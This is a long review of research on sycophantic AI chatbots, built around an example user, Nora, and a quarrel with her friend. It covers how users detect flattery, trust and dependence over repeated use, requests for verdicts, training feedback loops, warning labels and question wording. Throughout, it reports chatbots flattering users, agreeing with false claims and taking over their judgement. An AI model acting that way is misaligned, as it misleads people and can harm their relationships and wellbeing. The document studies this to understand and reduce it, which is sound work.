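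People find it easier to respond sensibly to excessive agreement when they can check the facts. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with the help of a language model. Those whose model agreed with false statements chose to rely on it only 58% of the time, and their trust in it fell, while trust rose in the group with an ordinary model. People similarly lose confidence in an algorithm after they see it make a mistake.

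### The tests that Reddit users invent

Some users deliberately test their chatbots to catch them agreeing too readily. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people spot sycophancy. They searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT with 73 related words, found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and studied a selection closely.

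Many users judged whether a chatbot was too agreeable by its wording, such as openings like "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Some saw closing offers like "Would you like me to…" as attempts to please them or keep them talking. These phrases are signs of flattery but weak evidence of whether the chatbot was right to agree, since a chatbot that calls every question excellent can still be right about some of them.

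Other users came closer to running an experiment. One who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them anyway. This is a better test because the user knew what the answer should have been. Including some strong ideas would also have shown whether the chatbot praised them more than the weak ones. Another user pretended to be a different person, an informal version of ELEPHANT's paired stories, in which researchers asked a model to judge the same conflict from both sides.

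Users also put the same question to other chatbots, compared the answers with books or search results, and checked whether the chatbot reversed itself. One user noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself on subjects from dental care to cars and concluded that it was made to agree with whoever was asking. These checks show how a chatbot tends to behave across several answers, which users need to know to judge how far to trust its agreement.

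Users who test a chatbot for flattery by retelling a dilemma in the third person can get false alarms, because the change of wording alone sometimes changes a model's verdict. If a user describes her quarrel as somebody else's and the chatbot gives a different verdict, the first answer may have been flattery, or the chatbot's verdicts may just be unstable. Forum posts can't show how often users mistake instability for flattery, since nobody knows whether the agreement they complained about was undeserved.

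### How the forum and the experiments can both be right

The Reddit users may describe their own experience accurately but still be unusual. Noshin and colleagues looked for posts by people who were already discussing the subject, so we can't tell from them how many users never notice. The whole collection came from 54,014 accounts, equal to about 0.5% of the forum's 11.2 million members. Even in this collection, only about 9% of the discussion showed serious concern about sycophancy, by a rough keyword count.

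Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and only 1% of them ever notice that it agrees too readily. Those 5 million people could easily fill a forum with accurate complaints, but an experiment with a random sample of users would find that about 99% had missed the problem. Forums also leave out cases where users believed the flattery, because those users don't know there is anything to complain about.

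The two groups also had different opportunities to notice excessive agreement. A Reddit user may have had months of conversations with ChatGPT and seen it praise a bad idea as warmly as a good one. A participant in the live chats had one conversation with one chatbot, and no reason to suspect that someone had told it to take sides. When agreement seems reasonable in one case, a user can't tell that the chatbot agrees too readily until it also agrees in a case where it shouldn't.

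Experience with AI may not be enough for people to notice sycophancy. Among Bo's students, neither frequent use of AI nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who would notice it, though a study of 24 people could easily miss such a link. But the agreeable chatbot seemed to do less damage to the beliefs of students who used AI more often. Perhaps they had learned to discount its answers without being able to say why.

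Many of the complaints on Reddit also concern work, such as a programming question or a business plan. People who resist flattery about their code can still fall for it about their conduct. Eight of Bo's students missed a fault in their own work that they could describe in general terms, and nothing suggests that they would have done better if the subject had been a quarrel.

### Why recognising flattery may not be enough

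*Ingratiation* (1964), Edward Jones's book on flattery between people, describes compliments and agreement with someone's opinions as two ways of winning favour. Jones pointed out that both work best when the other person sees no motive behind them, which is a problem for flatterers because those with the most to gain also arouse the most suspicion. Suspicion may be why Sun and Wang's complimentary chatbot failed. A chatbot with a neutral tone may arouse less suspicion than a person would, since many people presumably assume that a machine wants nothing from them.

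People are also poorly placed to judge flattery aimed at themselves. Roos Vonk, in *Self-serving interpretations of flattery* (2002), found that people who are flattered like the flatterer more than onlookers do, largely because they want to think well of themselves. If Nora's sister read the conversation, she might see at once that the chatbot was flattering Nora.

This could explain why readers of other people's conversations recognised sycophancy while participants in the political experiments thought chatbots on their side were unbiased. However, the two studies used different questions, with readers describing what the chatbot had done and participants judging whether it was biased. Researchers could settle the matter by asking users and onlookers the same questions about the same conversations.

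Flattery can also work on people who know it is insincere. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. Some participants knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still enjoyed the game more and thought better of the computer than people who received no praise did, and they responded much like participants who believed the praise was sincere.

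In *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta studied compliments from a shop that obviously wanted to sell something. People allowed for the motive when they gave a considered opinion of the shop, but they also kept a more favourable automatic reaction, which had more effect on what they did later. The same could happen to Nora, who might say that of course the chatbot took her side and still feel a little less need to ring Tess. Nobody has yet shown this for advice about quarrels, where the flattery comes with arguments and a verdict.

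Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford Report that users know chatbots flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The experiments offer only indirect evidence that users are unaware of this effect, because the questionnaires described in the preprint didn't ask participants whether the AI had changed their minds.

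The trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which people understated how far the advice had swayed them, is still the best evidence on whether people notice being influenced. Researchers could run a similar test on quarrels by recording how sure people are before the chat and asking them afterwards how sure they had been. If Nora's memory shifts along with her opinion, she may remember being 90% sure all along and sincerely report that the chatbot had no effect.

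## Trust and dependence over repeated use

Most experiments so far ended after one conversation. But Nora may go back to the chatbot a week later about her manager, and then again about her mother. Over time she may trust it more, prefer it to other people, use it out of habit or depend on it. Researchers sometimes measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

### Four things that can grow

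Nora's *trust* in the chatbot's competence or integrity is growing if she rates its judgement higher in the third week than in the first. Her *preference* for it depends on how she ranks it against other advisers. She may trust the chatbot no more than before and still choose it over her sister because it answers at midnight. To tell whether this preference is growing, researchers have to ask her about both advisers repeatedly or, better, record whom she actually turns to.

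*Habit* is use without much of a decision behind it. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), which is based on interviews with people who get emotional support from AI, one person said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically". In chat logs, a growing habit might appear as conversations that begin at the same time each evening, whether or not anything has happened.

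*Dependence* means that a person feels distressed or can't cope when the chatbot is unavailable. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) describes the questionnaire item "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". A stronger test would be to take the chatbot away from Nora for a week and see whether she could still settle a quarrel. Severe cases seem to be rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

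Trust and dependence can change separately. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, questions the common assumption that trust in a machine grows gradually as it performs well. Its participants thought less about whether to trust a chatbot than about what they could gain from it and the consequences of a mistake. If Nora reasons like this, she could use the chatbot more every month without her trust in it increasing.

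### Support that people expect from friends

The fullest evidence on repeated use of agreeable chatbots comes from five preregistered studies that Ibrahim and colleagues ran in early 2026 with 3,075 Americans. Three of the studies examined what support people want, what support an agreeable chatbot gives, and what people then expect from others.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would value four kinds of support. Some rated support from a person close to them and others rated support from an AI. People valued emotional support, meaning understanding and care ($d$ = 0.77), and esteem support, such as recognition of their strengths ($d$ = 0.64), much more from a close person than from an AI. They valued certainty about what to do somewhat more from a person ($d$ = 0.29), and practical information equally from both.

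The second study had 391 people discuss their situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. The agreeable one scored higher on emotional support ($d$ = 0.54) and esteem support ($d$ = 0.73), with no clear difference in information. So it was better at the kinds of support people mainly want from friends. But nobody rated a friend's reply, so the study can't show that the agreeable chatbot gave as much support as a friend would.

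In the third study, 592 people first named someone they would normally turn to. After the chat, those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. The effect was small ($d$ = 0.18), though a little larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. Participants were also only predicting a conversation, which might have gone better than they expected.

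### Three weeks of advice

The fourth study followed 1,364 people, broadly representative of US adults in age, gender and ethnicity, for three weeks. The team randomly assigned each person an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, on personal topics they picked from a list of 16. The topics involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

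Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one ($d$ = 0.19).

This difference could have arisen in two ways, which a simple version of the team's statistical model separates:

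$$\text{rating} = a + bS + ct + kSt$$

Here $S$ is 1 for the agreeable chatbot and 0 for the neutral one, and $t$ is the time since the start. The difference between the chatbots is $b$ at the start and grows by $k$ each week. If the difference were constant at 0.37 points, $b$ would be 0.37 and $k$ would be zero. If it started at zero and grew by 0.12 points a week, it would reach about the same size after three weeks, but we would have reason to expect a bigger difference after three months.

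Ibrahim and colleagues report that the shift appeared early and persisted, which is closer to the first pattern. They write in their summary that users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from the agreeable AI over three weeks, which is easy to misread as steady growth. It is also hard to tell how much people changed from the start, because the survey before the trial was about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly ones were about the participant's own chatbot.

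Participants did come to feel better understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. The feeling grew slightly with both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot, and faster with the agreeable one. This is surprising, because neither chatbot kept any memory of earlier conversations. Perhaps people learned how to explain themselves to the chatbot. No other rating that participants gave after each conversation increased. The agreeable chatbot seemed more helpful than the neutral one, left people in a better mood and made them more inclined to act on its advice, but these differences didn't grow.

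Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift in preference, perceived helpfulness for 48% and good mood for 34%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap, and people who already liked the chatbot may have rated it higher on all three. Feeling understood therefore seems to matter, but how much is unclear.

People with the agreeable chatbot were also less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group; $d$ = 0.20), though they spent about as much time with others. The team suggests that the chatbot raised the standard against which they compared other people. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, while the difference in the agreeable group was only 0.13 points. Someone like Nora might see her sister as often as before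 but notice more when her sister only half listens.

The results for preference and satisfaction both narrowly pass the usual 5% threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. The team had planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory. The agreeable and neutral groups did not clearly differ in intellectual humility, longer-term mood, feeling understood by other people, or thinking themselves better than average. The humility result is a little reassuring, since one might expect three weeks of agreement to make people surer that they are right.

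The effects weren't concentrated among people with few friends or those who trusted AI from the start. People without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly preference ratings can't show whether either chatbot drew people away from friends compared with having no chatbot.

### Which chatbot people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions and picked one to keep using. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

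Participants exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, so this shows an initial preference for agreement. Almost half still chose one of the other chatbots. Three messages are also too few to find out whether the advice is good.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed 2,028 UK adults for four weeks and found that first impressions can fade (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

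At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Psychologists call this a split between *liking* something and *wanting* it, and it can be an early sign of dependence. The evidence is suggestive at best, because most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot.

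Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by how their liking and wanting changed, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure means little on its own, because about a quarter of people would land in that group if both trends were random noise. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

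In Kirk's study, the feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week among participants, which directly contradicts the American trial. The two studies used different models and questions, and a chatbot that claims to have feelings is quite different from one that takes the user's side. Either difference could explain the conflict, so it is too early to say that people generally feel better understood the longer they use a chatbot.

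### Minutes, topics and dependence

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. People who trusted it more were also more dependent.

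The team did not control how long people chatted or how much they trusted the chatbot, so the cause could run either way. Someone may use a chatbot a lot because they are already isolated. A user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Average use stayed at just over five minutes a day throughout the four weeks, about what the researchers had asked for. If a habit was forming, it didn't raise that average.

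In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) assigned conversation topics at random, which strengthens their evidence about whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for the AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those who discussed impersonal subjects, such as how historical events shaped technology. The trial had no group without a chatbot, but the impersonal group partly makes up for this. Something about the personal conversations, and not just a month of using ChatGPT, probably changed people's preferences.

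Yet the people with personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent at the end than people who could talk about anything. So a person can come to prefer a chatbot for personal questions without becoming more dependent on it. Shi and colleagues' new figures measure preference, although their title uses the word "dependence".

There is less evidence that trust itself grows. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions had personal details from a survey or from earlier conversations, and one had none. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had these details. In *GROW* (2026), students came to trust a coaching chatbot over time, and their trust depended more on whether it consistently focused on their goals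 than on its warmth.

Neither finding shows whether the trust was deserved. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) states that it is unknown how people adjust to advice over repeated, natural conversations. All of Akbulut's participants had a chatbot, so some of the change might have come from answering the same questions every day. For example, in the older experiment *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness declined over a week in the control group as well as among people who used a companion chatbot.

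Daily chatbot use does not always affect people's social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or on word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

### Asking for verdicts

Researchers can also study dependence by looking at how often people ask an AI for a verdict instead of help in reaching their own. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides this oracle use into four roles and pairs each with an alternative that leaves more of the work to the user.

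| What she wants | Oracle use | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Is Tess jealous of me?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain what Tess did?" |
| A moral judgement | Evaluator: "Was I wrong?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see this?" |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I write to her?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| To write something | Ghost-writer: "Write Tess an apology." | Editor: "Make my draft warmer." |

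The team used a language model to sort messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations into these roles. When people wanted to understand someone or get a moral judgement, more than 90% of their messages were oracle use, compared with about half for decisions and writing.

The 90% figure partly reflects how people talk. "Was I wrong?" is the natural way to ask, and few people would ask a friend how different people might see it. Someone who asks for a verdict may still argue with it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their categories describe how people phrase questions, not what they do with the answers.

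In the older collection, which covers ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, requests for interpretations and moral judgements made up a growing share of personal questions, while requests for options became less common. But when each type of request was measured as a share of all messages, including those about code or homework, only the growth in requests for interpretations was clear.

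Public collections can't be used to track one person for years, so the team also asked people to donate their own chat histories. Fifty-two people donated 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle use rose over that period, with a correlation with time of 0.80. This suggests a steady rise but not necessarily a large one, since a share that rose by half a point every three months could produce the same correlation.

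The donors were also unusual. Of the 932 people who started the first survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. Only 52 of those finished. People embarrassed by their history may have dropped out, and people already worried about their use may have been keen to take part.

Even for these 52, the rise could have several causes. Models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and it makes sense to ask a better adviser for more. Some donors probably started later, so the early messages may come from a different mix of people. Requests for verdicts did rise in these messages, but that doesn't show that using a chatbot makes someone ask for more of them.

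### What people believe about their own use

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. Guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers, so they did only modestly better than chance.

Most of the errors in the self-reports ran in the same direction. People apparently think they use AI to help them reason, when they more often ask it what to do. Across the group, asking the AI to make a decision came fourth in the self-reports but first in the messages. Asking it to lay out different perspectives came second in the self-reports and second to last in the messages.

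Imperfect sorting may account for some of the mismatch. The language model and the human experts agreed on roughly 70% of messages in a test sample, and "What should I do?" is hard to distinguish from "What could I do?" Donors may have had good reasons to classify some messages differently. However, 51 of the 52 donors accepted the report on their use as accurate, and about two thirds were surprised by it.

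Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount and 4 said less than they wanted. When the researchers asked them to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for verdicts and decisions. One wanted to "follow my gut instincts". Some of these intentions may not have lasted, because the question invited people to name a change and they had just seen in the report how often they asked the AI what to think or do. The researchers didn't check whether anyone's behaviour changed.

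### What makes people ask for verdicts

Two further studies looked for causes. In a preregistered experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were facing. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought the AI was another participant. Oracle use made up 20.0% of messages when people knew it was an AI and 11.1% when they thought it was a human. People who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask it for a verdict.

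People seem readier to hand a judgement to a machine than to a stranger. But the AI probably wrote differently when it played a human, which could also have affected what people asked. A stranger is also a weak comparison, because people may be more willing to ask someone they know. Nora, for example, might happily ask her sister, "Should I write to Tess?"

For the second study, the team sorted 95,405 messages from 1,015 participants in the earlier three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Oracle use, meaning requests for a verdict, made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The agreeable and challenging chatbots therefore each received about one more such request per hundred messages than the neutral one. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects what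 people ask.

The challenging chatbot had the same effect, so agreement can't be the explanation. A chatbot that takes either side seems to lead people to ask for more verdicts.

Cheng and colleagues also report that oracle use grew significantly over the 12 sessions with the agreeable chatbot (a correlation of 0.62 with time) but not with the neutral one (0.40). Each trend has only 12 data points, so the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't show that agreement makes people ask for verdicts more and more often.

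### Approval and regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

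Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. But when users had apparently come to believe something false, ratings were still above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed the error.

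The rated conversations also contained more of these patterns at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because new models came out, different people may have been giving ratings, and users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. They looked at each conversation separately, so the increase doesn't show that any individual was becoming more dependent.

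### The proposed loop

Several of these teams worry about a feedback loop. Nora likes an agreeable answer, so she rates it highly and comes back. Her ratings and those of millions of others then help train the next model, which agrees even more. Different evidence supports each step.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agreement leads to approval | Experiments with random assignment, over minutes and weeks |
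| Approval leads to return | Mostly stated intentions |
| Returning users reward agreement with ratings | Patterns in real ratings, no experiment |
| Training on approval increases agreement | Experiments on models, with mixed results |
| The whole loop | Untested |

The best-supported link is between an AI's agreement and users' approval, with evidence ranging from the *Science* experiments to the three-week trial. But more agreement doesn't always please people more, as Conlon and Schwardmann found with their more sycophantic chatbot. In Kirk's trial, moderately relationship-seeking chatbots were more popular than extreme ones.

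The evidence that people return more often to agreeable chatbots is much weaker than it looks. In the *Science* experiments, people said they were more willing to come back to an agreeable chatbot. Participants in the longer trials did come back, but the researchers paid them to do so on a schedule. They weren't free to stop using a chatbot that agreed too much, or to use a helpful one more often. A better test would give people either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, let them use it whenever they liked, and count how often they did so over several months.

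Training a model on approval can make it agree more readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after training on human preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite one such result, in which pushing Claude 2 harder towards answers that a reward model scored highly increased some of its sycophantic features. Their own experiment with AI-written grading instructions suggests a similar effect, though they don't claim that all training with AI graders has it.

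A test by Sharma and colleagues suggests otherwise. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the best answers using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the rest, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour. Developers can also train against sycophancy directly, as Anthropic has done. If the feedback loop were strong, each generation of models should be clearly more agreeable than the last, but Klem and Peters didn't find this when they compared their 2026 results with those from 2025.

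Even a real loop needn't run out of control. Suppose something makes chatbots agree slightly more, and each round of use and training adds back a fraction $g$ of the latest increase. For $g$ below 1, the total increase is the original one multiplied by

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - g}$$

If $g$ is below 1, the loop enlarges the original increase and then levels off. The increase becomes about 1.4 times as large when $g$ is 0.3 and ten times as large when $g$ is 0.9. If $g$ is 1 or more, agreement keeps growing until something else stops it. A single weak link in the loop keeps $g$ small. If Nora enjoys being told she was right but doesn't open the chatbot more often because of it, and her ratings hardly affect the next model, the loop adds almost nothing. Nobody has yet estimated $g$ for a real chatbot.

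## What protects a person who asks for advice

Nora can't retrain her chatbot, but she can learn that chatbots tend to flatter people and word her question with that in mind. Learning about this sycophancy gives her *awareness*, but she has *resistance* only if the chatbot's agreement sways her less as a result. So far, researchers have found awareness much easier to produce than resistance.

### Warning labels

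The main evidence comes from the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They had 2,610 people talk to an agreeable chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot was modelled on the one in the *Science* live chats. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner throughout the conversation with a plain notice that the chatbot was AI, a *sycophancy warning* ("It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"), or a *harm warning*, which added that this behaviour has hurt people's relationships and well-being.

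The sycophancy and harm warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, respectively. People who saw either warning also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to return to it. But they felt just as understood by it, and neither warning clearly changed how right they felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The plain notice had no detectable effect. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, recent legislative proposals focus on this kind of label.

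The team concludes that warnings shift perceptions without reducing influence, which is slightly stronger than the data allow. The team had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective if the results ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. By that rule, the harm warning was ineffective for willingness to repair. But for feeling in the right, either warning could still have a benefit of about 0.2, roughly a third of the gap between the agreeable and disapproving chatbots in the live chats. The estimated drops in feeling right (0.08 and 0.09) were also close to the drop in performance trust (0.11), which was statistically significant.

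Everyone in the experiment talked to an agreeable chatbot, so the results can't show how much its agreeableness influenced them. Participants gave their ratings right after one conversation, and nobody knows whether a banner would have more or less effect after a month of daily use.

Warnings do work in some settings. Fact-checking labels make people less likely to believe and share false content. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to discount because it concerns a person's view of herself rather than a claim about the world. Nora might also accept that chatbots flatter people but assume it only happens to others. The team cites Marvel and Ju (2026), who similarly found that warnings didn't stop agreeable chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

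### Lessons about sycophancy

A lesson can teach people what to do about flattery, not just that it exists. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested such a lesson on 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival in imagined emergencies, discussed each ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did two of these tasks before the lesson and two after.

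All participants watched a video that explained sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep personal assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. The odds that GPT-4o would repeat a participant's mistake at the same place in the ranking were about three quarters lower in the second group than in the first. But GPT-4o carried over just as many of the second group's mistakes in total, and that group's final rankings were no better.

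The lesson therefore changed the chatbot's answers somewhat but didn't detectably improve people's decisions. With 60 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also can't show whether awareness alone helps, since both groups watched the same introductory video.

Conlon and Schwardmann's test is weaker because it compared people who already differed in their awareness of sycophancy. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the chatbot's advice much like everyone else. But the ordinary chatbot in their experiment didn't entrench people's leanings, so there was little harm for awareness to prevent.

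### How the wording changes the answer

If people struggle to resist agreement, it may help to ask in a way that invites less of it. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten assertions, some stated plainly and others beginning with phrases like "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

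Responses to questions showed almost no sycophancy, and responses to assertions scored about 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy was higher when the user stated a belief than when they made a bare assertion, and slightly higher again when they expressed a conviction. Scores were low overall, and at least half were 0 or 1.

The team then tried several remedies on the assertions. The table gives the reductions, calculated from the published estimates, that each remedy made in the odds of a reply scoring above any given level.

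| Remedy | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Change "I believe" to "the user believes" | 21% |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Have the model turn the assertion into a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Have a separate model write the question and pass it on | 81% |

The last method probably worked best because the answering model never received the user's opinion. A question also contains less to agree with, which may be the main reason the scores were low.

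This would explain why *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from questions. The study presented 300 romantic problems, each in eight wordings, to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In one problem, the user still felt jealous despite a partner's constant reassurance. Some versions ended with "Should I stop feeling this way?" and others with "I don't know if I should stop feeling this way." Phrasing the doubt as a question adds little, because both sentences express the same doubt after the same first-person story.

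The user's implied opinion sometimes mattered more. Half of the versions were worded as if the user was right, for instance by ending with "I don't have to stop feeling this way, right?" When the researchers followed up with "Are you sure?", human raters found that GPT-5 Mini accepted the user's premises in 93% to 99% of replies to these versions and 60% to 81% of replies to the others. Gemini showed no such consistent pattern.

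Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested how emotional and social cues affect nine models whose weights anyone can download. Some of the test material came from Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the poster. Adding "I really need you to tell me that I am not the asshole here" raised the share of replies that cleared the poster by about 15 percentage points in a check on a subset of posts. Adding "I am really hurt and overwhelmed" raised it by 5 points. Asking for independent judgement lowered it by 4 points, but lowered agreement with unsupported statements by 20 points.

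The effect of the user's confidence was less clear here than in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues. Sounding modest apparently does not protect the user, since several models agreed far more with the unsupported statements when the user wrote "I may be wrong, but I think…" than when the user asked for an independent judgement.

### Nora's question in four versions

Nora is already asking a question, "Was I wrong?", but she asks it after telling the story from her side. She could ask about the quarrel in other ways.

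| Version | What Nora might write | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking approval | "I really need to hear that I was right to miss Tess's wedding after what she did." | Increases agreement in tests on Reddit quarrels |
| Neutral question | "Tess told other guests about my debts. We quarrelled and I missed her wedding. Was that wrong?" | Removing a stated opinion helps, but a question mark alone may not |
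| From Tess's side | "I told guests about a friend's debts. I rang twice to apologise, but she missed my wedding, where she had promised to read. Was I wrong?" | Can expose a chatbot that sides with whoever asks |
| Considerations only | "Don't say who was right. What might each of us have overlooked, and what else would you need to know?" | No direct test in these studies |

The best-supported change is to leave out the plea for approval. Nora should also leave out her own verdict, including loaded words such as "betrayed", though the evidence for this mostly concerns general claims rather than quarrels.

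Writing from Tess's side works better as a check than as a source of advice. If the chatbot clears Nora when she asks as herself and clears Tess when she asks as Tess, Nora has little reason to trust either answer. If it blames Nora both times, she has better reason to take the criticism seriously. To write Tess's version honestly, Nora would also have to mention the phone calls and the reading, which may be the greatest benefit of the exercise, although nobody has tested this.

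The case for asking only for considerations is indirect. It rests on Landes and colleagues' finding that people adopt verdicts without needing good reasons, and on Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that even a one-sided reply can counter a person's leaning. Researchers still need to compare what people do after receiving considerations with what they do after receiving a verdict.

A weakness of all the wording studies is that they measured agreement rather than good judgement. Huang and colleagues used only quarrels in which the forum had blamed the poster, so any wording that made a model harsher looked like an improvement. Telling the chatbot that "some people think I may actually be the asshole" tended to reduce agreement with the user. But the model may have agreed with "some people" instead, which would be just as unhelpful to someone who had done nothing wrong.

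### Chatbots that challenge the user

Nora wouldn't need to choose her words so carefully if the chatbot questioned her account without being asked. But people might avoid such a chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, just over half picked the agreeable one.

Other evidence suggests that developers could reduce agreement without driving users away. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people rate replies with five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people whether they would use the same chatbot again, with a real chance that their answer would count. They were, if anything, slightly less willing to return to the more sycophantic version. These results favour moderation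 but don't show that users want criticism.

A more serious objection is that criticism can be as undeserved as praise. If a chatbot finds fault with everyone, its criticism gives Nora no evidence that she did anything wrong. The criticism may still sway her, as the disapproving chatbot in the *Science* live chats may have swayed people who had done nothing wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues' paper on warning labels proposes chatbots that offer several perspectives or, like the Socratic assistant, interview users before judging. This seems more promising than automatic disagreement because questions can bring out facts that change the verdict in either direction, but the paper didn't test such a chatbot.

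### People in distress

Some people turn to a chatbot because they badly need support. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation who deliberately sought affirming replies, and argue that developers shouldn't try to remove sycophancy entirely. Affirmation may be valuable to someone who has nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot that aggressively questions that person could make things worse.

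These posts show that people want affirmation and feel helped by it, but they don't show whether those people are better off later. A user with health anxiety warned on the same forum that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics without question whenever they asked, which kept the anxiety going or made it worse.

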